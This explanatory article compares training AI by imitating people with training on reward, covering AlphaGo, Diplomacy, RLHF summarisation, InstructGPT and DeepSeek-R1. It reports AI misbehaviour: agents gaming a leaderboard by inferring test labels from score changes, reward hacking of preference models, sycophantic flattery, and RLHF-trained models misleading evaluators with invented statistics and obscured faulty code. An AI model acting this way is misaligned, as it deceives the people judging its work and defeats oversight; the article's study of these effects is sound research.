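The 97% probably overstates how well the best method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some kept whichever random starting point scored best or worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. Their best method also beat the human-tuned ones on mathematics and programming data with only its settings adjusted, which is stronger evidence than the 97%. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They blame the weak preferences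 they extracted from the base model, and suspect that a better way of questioning it would help.

### Questions people cannot answer reliably

In the running example, labellers who share a misconception choose A when the truth is B. Hiring more of them or checking whether they agree doesn't help because, as Li and Cai show, disagreements between labellers can't be used to detect an error they all share. A student might still answer B if it has learned from pre-training that B is true and the labels on other questions suggest that the task is to tell the truth. But a student that predicts what people believe will match the labels better than one that predicts what is true, so training for a long time favors answering A.

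One response is to do without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels in which a base model can predict each label from the others and no two contradict each other. They tested this on a task that people do badly, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. A model given the labels from the search was right about 80% of the time, the same as with true labels.

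A model fine-tuned on its own labels was 68.0% accurate at judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% when it was fine-tuned on human labels. Each human training label came from one annotator, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four, so a vote might have produced better training labels too.

The search also produced better labels than a set with the same number of random errors. This seems to conflict with the finding that random errors do the least harm, but random errors may need more examples to cancel out than the comparison used. The labelled examples had to fit in a prompt, which had room for only 160 in one of the tasks.

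This kind of search finds a distinction the model already makes, which may not be the one the researchers want. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were asked to sort political statements into true and false, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same answer, or when some questions had no definite answer.

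Another approach is to train a model on easy questions with trusted labels and hope that it applies the same standard to hard ones. This did not reliably solve these problems either. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that training on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved a model's average score but not its score on puzzles rated above 2000.

Some trusted answers to the hard questions therefore seem necessary, if only to check what the student has learned. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs and labels. In one, a student trained on a particular labeller's answers is better than that labeller, and in the other it is worse. Without true labels, no method can guarantee better than even odds of telling which world it is in. They also prove that the number of true labels needed to choose well between labellers depends on how many differences between the resulting students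 remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. A modest set of verified answers could be enough when there are only a few labellers to compare.

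## Go with and without human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Because the rules determine the winner, a program can learn from the results of games without human labels. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a superhuman Go program that started from human games, and then a stronger one that used none.

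### AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, began by training a neural network to imitate human players. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs, setting aside a million for testing. The network's first choice matched the human move in 57.0% of the test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

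On its own, the network seems to have played worse than the people it copied, who all ranked at least 6 dan on their Go server. It rated 1,517 on the paper's scale, while Crazy Stone, an older program that had reached 6 dan on the same server, rated 1,929. The chess model tuned on Nakamura's games also played worse than he did.

A copy of the network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The researchers trained it with a policy gradient, scoring each win +1 and each loss −1. This took one day and 1.28 million games, whereas the imitation training had taken about three weeks on the same number of processors. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only by imitation.

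Self-play also produced the data for a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained the network on complete human games, it memorised the results of those games, and its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. They then replaced the human games with 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error was almost the same on training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

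The finished program, AlphaGo, used these networks to guide a search through possible continuations. The imitative network worked better inside this search than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while training on reward concentrates on the best one. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

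### AlphaGo Zero

For AlphaGo Zero (2017), described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the researchers started from a network with random parameters. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats the following loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position to one it has not yet examined, and the network estimates the value there.
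2. After enough simulations, the program plays one of the moves they tried most often.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the winner, z.
4. The network trains to bring p closer to the share of simulations that tried each move, and v closer to z.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it generates the next games.

At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

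Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, n is their number, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term directs the early simulations to moves the network considers likely. It shrinks as a move gets more trials, so the results increasingly decide which move comes next.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but looking ahead gives them values of −0.2, +0.2 and −0.4. If those values stay fixed and c is 1, the 1,600 simulations try A about 48 times, B about 1,540 times and C about 12 times. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 3%, 96% and 1%. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can look further along the promising lines.

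Step 4 uses the same cross-entropy loss as imitation, but the target comes from the program's own search instead of from a person. In this respect it resembles rejection sampling, in which a model copies its own best outputs. The program mixes random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, so it can try a good move even if the network assigns it a very low probability.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm but started by imitating human games, so starting with imitation did not limit it to human level. Its loss to AlphaGo Zero doesn't prove that the human games held it back, because Master also used hand-designed descriptions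 of the board.

For a more controlled comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on the human amateur games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days. Yet the self-play program had overtaken the human-trained one within the first 24 hours, so predicting human moves more accurately did not make the network a stronger player.

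The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of imitation. Self-play produced about thirty times as many games as the human collection contained, and its training targets were probabilities for every move, while each human example gave only the move played. But these differences are also practical advantages of self-play, since nobody can collect another 4.7 million games from strong amateurs.

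AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use. It later went beyond the human record, playing previously unknown variations more often than the standard ones. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are long forced capturing sequences, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

### Why self-play worked

Go suits this method unusually well. The program can work out exactly which position follows from any move, so its simulations are always accurate. The usual human scoring rules are ambiguous when players stop before settling their borders, so the researchers trained the program with a version that gives every final position an exact score.

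Games are also cheap. The three-day run produced about 19 per second, and a mistake cost nothing except computing time.

In self-play, the opponent always has about the same strength as the learner. A beginner who played only professionals would lose every game. Every score would be −1, so subtracting the average would leave zero each time, and the beginner would have nothing to learn from. Against an equal opponent, wins and losses are about equally common, so the results show which moves helped.

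Even a game of Go between two players who move at random has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero's first networks could learn from such games which final positions count as wins, and then which earlier positions tend to lead to them. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

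Exact rules and games that take little compute to play are not enough when a program has to cooperate with people. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods approach a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent, provided the game is balanced. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), this guarantee disappears when the game involves cooperation, because many conventions can work and people may use only a few of them. For example, programs that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

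In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all write their orders at the same time, and one player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play without any human games. In a two-player version, it averaged 87% of the available score over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. They then tested the seven-player version by placing one program among six copies of another, where equally good players would each average 14.3%:

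| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The two training runs used the same method with different random seeds, yet each resulting agent did badly among copies of the other. This suggests that the agents had learned incompatible conventions and that weak play alone does not explain DORA's low score against SearchBot.

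The 2022 study added a penalty for departing from human play. During planning, each simulated player maximised

expected score − λ · KL(p, p_human)

where p_human is a network that imitates human games. This has the same form as the KL penalty used with language models. The size of λ varied at random between the simulated players, so some followed human habits closely and others pursued the score more freely. The finished program, Diplodocus, used a low λ for its own moves but expected other players to be more conventional.

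In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is much larger.

Starting from human games was not enough by itself. A program that started with imitation but then trained without the penalty drifted away from human play and scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, compared with 28–29% for Diplodocus and 13% for DORA. The human games were useful because they contain information about how people tend to cooperate, which is not in the rules of Diplomacy.

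### The argument about language models

Silver, lead author on both AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI to return to learning mainly from its own actions. They accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people reproduces many human abilities, but argue that it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas, because useful human text is running out and doesn't contain undiscovered theorems and technologies.

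Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that come from human opinion. If an expert scores a cake recipe without anyone baking it, a program can't learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes good. A "grounded" reward would come from the people who eat the cake. They suggest exam results as a reward for a language tutor and measured strength for a program that designs materials. A user could also set a broad goal, such as getting fitter. A network would then combine signals such as heart rate and sleep into a score, and adjust it when the user was dissatisfied.

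The argument for doing without human judgement is strong where the measurement captures what people want. But most of these rewards lack the advantages that made Go easy. Exam results take months to arrive, no simulator reproduces a student exactly, and a bad lesson harms the student. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems. They expect that to change now that AI agents can act on computers and in laboratories. Even their leading mathematical example, AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs.

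Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that large language models are a dead end. Sutton objected that next-token prediction gives a model no goal in the world, so the model cannot learn from what happens afterwards that it acted wrongly. Patel suggested that imitation could still provide a prior, a starting point that later experience improves. Sutton replied that a prior has to be about some truth, and that a language model has no such truth to check itself against.

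In a follow-up essay, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Developers can take a base model and reward it for solving hard mathematics problems. The reward supplies a standard of right and wrong, whether or not the base model had one. Patel expects that a method needing no human data will probably win eventually, as one did in Go, but sees no reason why the first superhuman general system must use such a method.

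AlphaGo is evidence for Patel's point. Its first network was trained only to predict human moves, not to win, yet it gave self-play a useful start. Sutton's objection is therefore stronger against stopping at imitation than against starting with it. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can learn without imitating people first, but only where random play already earns rewards.

An untrained language model almost never earns any reward. If it chooses uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Many answers may be acceptable, but nearly all random strings would still score zero. Training on reward therefore needs the coverage that pre-training provides. Similar problems can occur in games. Bakhtin and colleagues show a Diplomacy position in which random sampling would find one of the two orders that save a player only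 about once in a million tries. DORA avoided this problem by making small changes to orders that were already good.

Sutton's own programme doesn't start by grading random text, so this practical point doesn't refute it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, a company the two founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If so, AlphaGo Zero is an imperfect model for their approach too, since it trained in a perfect simulator and stopped learning when training ended.

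Silver's case is partly scientific. According to Physics World, Silver told a forum in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge doesn't answer how it "can learn for itself to solve problems". Someone could agree with this and still use human text to build the most capable system available today.

Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*) and has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). These announcements contain no technical results, so they are evidence of investors' confidence but not of whether the method works outside games. Three of the six new cofounders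 worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Bakhtin and colleagues note that AlphaStar's training also included a penalty for moving away from human play.

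## Summaries and answers ranked by people

Unlike a game of Go, a comparison of two summaries has no rules that determine the winner. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore used people as judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. At OpenAI, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first by having them imitate the posters' own summaries and then by rewarding summaries that people preferred. Because the task stayed the same, the experiment allows a fairly direct comparison between imitating people's writing and learning from their preferences.

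The data consisted of 123,169 posts, more than half of them about relationships, each with a 24- to 48-token summary written by the person who posted it. Stiennon and colleagues had reason to expect imitation to fall short, partly because its loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

### From comparisons to a score

The training had four steps, which the researchers repeated as they collected more data:

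1. They fine-tuned a model similar to GPT-3 on the posters' summaries.
2. Paid labellers read a post and two summaries of it, and chose the better one. The summaries came from various versions of the model and from the posters. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.
3. The researchers trained a preference model to predict these choices. It started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number as the summary's score.
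4. They used reinforcement learning to raise the score of the fine-tuned model's summaries, with a KL penalty for moving away from where it started.

The loss for the preference model is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(x, y) is the score of summary y for post x, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model gives each summary a 50% chance of being the labeller's choice. A summary that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen summary leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Step 4 is the non-imitative part of the training.

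The labels were noisy even though the researchers trained the labellers and stayed in contact with them. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels would have made the data more reliable, but the researchers usually collected only one to cover more summaries.

### Summaries better than the ones people wrote

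People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. For the feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%. Its summaries tended to be longer, which helped them cover more of each post, but after an adjustment for length people still preferred them about 65% of the time.

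Labellers also rated summaries out of 7. The larger feedback model got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters and 20% for an imitative model of the same size. The imitative model was therefore about as good as the people it copied.

The feedback models also did well on news articles, although they were trained only on Reddit posts. The larger one averaged 5.25 out of 7, against 4.41 for the imitative model trained on Reddit and 5.4 for one trained on news summaries. The human-written news summaries averaged 5.54, less than the 6.23 that labellers gave to the first three sentences of each article. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred those sentences. In these cases, 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article, faults that a perfect imitator would have copied.

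Beating the posters is a modest achievement, since they were summarising their own posts for a forum and weren't professional writers. Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues considered it too expensive to have them spend a similar amount of time writing careful demonstrations. The study therefore can't show which is the better use of labellers' time.

Human feedback can also improve imitation by improving the examples a model copies. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model revised its summaries using people's written comments on 100 of them, and the researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. People preferred this model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Both figures have margins of error of 5 points, but the model trained on revisions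 also won 57% of direct comparisons with the other.

### Optimising the score too far

A preference model predicts people's choices imperfectly, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better summary. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained several language models against an earlier preference model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but as optimisation grew stronger, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell. Eventually, the summaries that scored higher were the ones people liked less.

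The most extreme model had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final feedback models. Its summaries loosely followed a template. Whether a post was about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, the model wrote that somebody was stubbornly doing something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

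The preference model was trained on comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries, so its scores for stranger ones were unreliable. Strong optimisation tends to select summaries whose scores are too high. Suppose one summary in a thousand is nonsense that the preference model rates above everything else. Choosing the best of four summaries selects nonsense 0.4% of the time, while choosing the best of a thousand selects it 63% of the time. The KL penalty helps by keeping the language model's output close to the kind of text the preference model was trained on.

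The preference model also makes errors on ordinary summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Optimising the model's score therefore pushes the language model towards longer summaries than people want. The score was still a better target than ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a human summary. Optimising ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner and never produced ones as good.

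*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies the effect more systematically. Measuring small differences in human preference takes a great many labels, so a "gold" preference model replaced people in labelling the data used to train other preference models. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Later work found a similar rise and fall with direct preference optimisation, even though it has no separate preference model.

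The signal also weakens as the language model improves, so further progress depends on differences that people find hard to judge. Labellers agreed with one another 71% of the time when they compared two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitative model, but around 60% of the time when both summaries came from the feedback model of the same size. The preference model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%.

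### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor also ranked four to nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs for the preference model to learn from. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without any human answers or labels.

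People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and rankings, while GPT-3 was trained on neither, so this comparison doesn't show how much the rankings contributed.

Among models of the same size, 175 billion parameters, people rated GPT-3 lowest. Its ratings improved considerably with a prompt containing good examples, improved again with training on demonstrations, and were highest when training also used the rankings. People preferred the answers of this last model, InstructGPT, to those of the demonstration-only model about 73% of the time.

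That figure is for the whole second stage, which used more prompts than the first and about twelve times as much computation. The researchers didn't test whether another 33,000 demonstrations would have closed the gap. Better demonstrations might have helped too, given how well LIMA did with 1,000 well-chosen ones. GPT-3 did worse when Ouyang and colleagues tuned it on the FLAN datasets instead of their own demonstrations. Those datasets consist largely of tasks such as classification, whereas 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

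Comparisons help partly by showing the model what not to write, which doesn't require additional human judgements. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) started with fewer than ten samples of one person's writing. They had the model write its own attempts, and assumed that the person's version was always better and that later versions of the model wrote better than earlier ones. Training on these automatic comparisons raised the win rate by an average of 11 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same samples.

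Shaikh and colleagues also give a condition under which their method would outperform the person it learned from. But the method assumes that person's writing is the best possible by the person's own standards, and if that were true, the model could not do better by those standards. To learn that one of its answers is better than a demonstration, a model needs a judge that can rank that answer higher.

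### Why choosing can teach more than writing

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. A reader can tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to write either. Computer scientists say that verification is easier than generation, and call the difference the generation–verification gap.

In the running example, 30% of people write the correct answer, B. Suppose that when the same people see B next to A or C, 80% choose B, and that they have no preference between A and C. A preference model that fits these choices exactly gives B a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.5, training on that score multiplies B's weight relative to the others by 16:

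0.3 × 16 / (0.3 × 16 + 0.7) = 87%

The trained model is right more often than people are when they write their own answers, and more often than a single person is when choosing between two answers. The preference model combines many noisy choices into a consistent score, much as a vote does. But unlike the vote among chess players, it can favor an answer that most people wouldn't have given.

### Why reinforcement learning helps

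Developers can also train a model on comparisons without reinforcement learning, by using direct preference optimisation. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning with a separate preference model and new samples usually works better.

In principle, scoring new samples with a preference model should add nothing to the human comparisons it was trained on. The preference model learns only from those comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than they do. The new samples add no human judgements, because the preference model scores them.

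Swamy and colleagues make this precise using a correspondence between language models and scores. Every language model defines a score for a text, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Conversely, the exponential formula for training with a KL penalty gives the best language model for any score. If the preference model can represent exactly the same scores as the language model, and training finds the best fit each time, both routes end at the same language model.

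Their experiments contradicted this. They used the Reddit summarisation task with Pythia, a family of open models, and gave both routes the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser. For the longer route, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the preference model, and trained on the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. They then tested several explanations:

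| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The longer route stays closer to the starting model | Give both routes the same penalty | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the best model easier to find | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Preference models benefit more from varied data | Take all the comparisons from one model's summaries | The longer route still helped |
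| Scoring a summary is simpler than writing one | Ask for two-word summaries | The gap shrank to about 1 point |
| Scoring a summary is simpler than writing one | Score summaries by their word overlap with a human one | The gap disappeared |

They favor the explanation that a simple rule can be enough to score a summary, whereas writing one requires a suitable choice at every token. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler rules, so the preference model can learn a good scoring rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then does the computation needed to turn that rule into a way of writing. In support of this explanation, preference models much smaller than the language model were almost as good at picking out its best summaries.

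The last two tests remove the advantage in different ways. Writing a two-word summary is hardly more complicated than scoring one. When the score is word overlap with the human summary, a scorer has to know that summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The overlap test is more convincing because two-word summaries may leave any method little room to improve, whereas another pass of direct training still raised the overlap score slightly, so the models hadn't reached a limit.

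The explanation also predicts that the two routes would become equally good with unlimited comparisons. Swamy and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because the gap stayed about the same for every amount of data they tried. Their experiments compare two ways of using rankings, so the 10 to 12 points don't measure the advantage of rankings over demonstrations.

### Errors that judges miss

The same process makes a model worse when people prefer the wrong answer. Suppose that B is the correct answer, but 60% of people choose A over B and 60% choose C over B. The preference model then scores B below A and C, and training with β = 0.5 reduces the share of correct answers from 30% to 16%.

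InstructGPT learned some of its labellers' habits. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their instruction to labellers to reward humility.

People also tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, according to an analysis of Anthropic's preference data described in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Optimising answers against a preference model sometimes made them more agreeable and less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in the comparisons changes the trained model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the model encouraged a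 user who claimed to be God.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval also makes errors harder to notice. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

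The researchers trained the question-answering model with two preference models, one trained on evaluations of answers to this kind of question and the other on general chatbot comparisons. There weren't enough human evaluations to train a preference model for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They used these tests in place of the students' judgement because the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

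| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model for this kind of question | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Preference model from chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy programming tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the chatbot preference model. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

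Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant, but afterwards they were more coherent and sometimes included invented statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before, 558 seconds instead of 540. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often.

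The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is too much for most people to read carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. The figures in the table are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but they still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to exploit a faulty judge. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real systems.

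### Help for the judges

One response is to look for signs of error in the model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that does this. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues trained. A detector that finds planted faults may therefore miss the ones that ordinary training produces.

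Another approach is to give judges an AI assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studies people who check whether sentences are factually correct, with help from an AI that can search the web and quote what it finds. On the sentences where the AI was less confident, it was also less accurate than the human raters. This is a reason to let the AI rate the sentences it is more confident about and leave the rest to people. It also makes assistance risky, because the AI's verdict is least reliable on the difficult sentences, where people most need help. The quotations could still help a rater who ignores the verdict.

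An AI can also replace the human labels. In the 2025 experiment where a model labelled its own training data, its labels worked slightly better than human ones for choosing the more helpful and harmless answer. But people's votes determined the correct answers in that test, so a judge could score well while making the same mistakes as the voters. A language model trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to repeat those mistakes.

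## DeepSeek-R1: reward compared with copied solutions

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check a model's result without human judgment. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that it had trained largely on such checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received no demonstrations after pre-training, while DeepSeek-R1 learned from both demonstrations and reward. DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate R1's solutions, so its results help compare learning an ability through reward with copying it from a model that already has it.

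### Rewarding right answers

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. A short prompt told the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Half of the reward was for a correct final answer and half for using the tags. A program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran tests on code. The content of the reasoning had no effect on the reward. The researchers had seen language models learn to exploit preference models, so they didn't use them for these tasks.

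The training algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem, and the two right ones score 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If none or all of the answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

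R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question. A group of 16 has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer if the model solves the problem 15% of the time, but only a 1.6% chance if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time. GRPO, like other policy-gradient methods, therefore depends on pre-training to make correct answers likely enough to be sampled.

The full objective also limits how far the model can move in response to one batch of answers:

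maximise the average of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A) − β · KL

A is the advantage, and ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain until the model samples new answers. Guo and colleagues set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's changes but did not tie it to the base model.

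An older algorithm, PPO, usually gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the final score from a partial answer. This network is often about as large as the language model, and the score is hard to predict when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO avoids the second network by comparing the scores of answers within the group.

### Higher scores and longer answers

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The average human entrant scored 37.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, while human specialists who could search the web scored 81.2%. These tests can't show whether the model could go beyond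 human knowledge, because people already knew all the answers.

Its answers also grew steadily longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one example, it stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "wait" several times and started again. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. This is only rough evidence of more checking, since longer answers contain more of most words and the words counted also included "but" and "however".

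Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to the model's own adaptation. Their settings mattered too, because accuracy and response length both jumped when they doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

Long reasoning can achieve more than a vote among short answers because each attempt within it can build on the last. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with single answers. The two models differ in more than reasoning length, but GPT-4o's small gain shows how little voting helps when a model rarely finds the right answer.

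R1-Zero had already seen examples of reasoning in its pre-training text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code. The researchers found that some of the web pages in that text also included answers written by OpenAI's models. To check that the method didn't depend on text from earlier reasoning models, they also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

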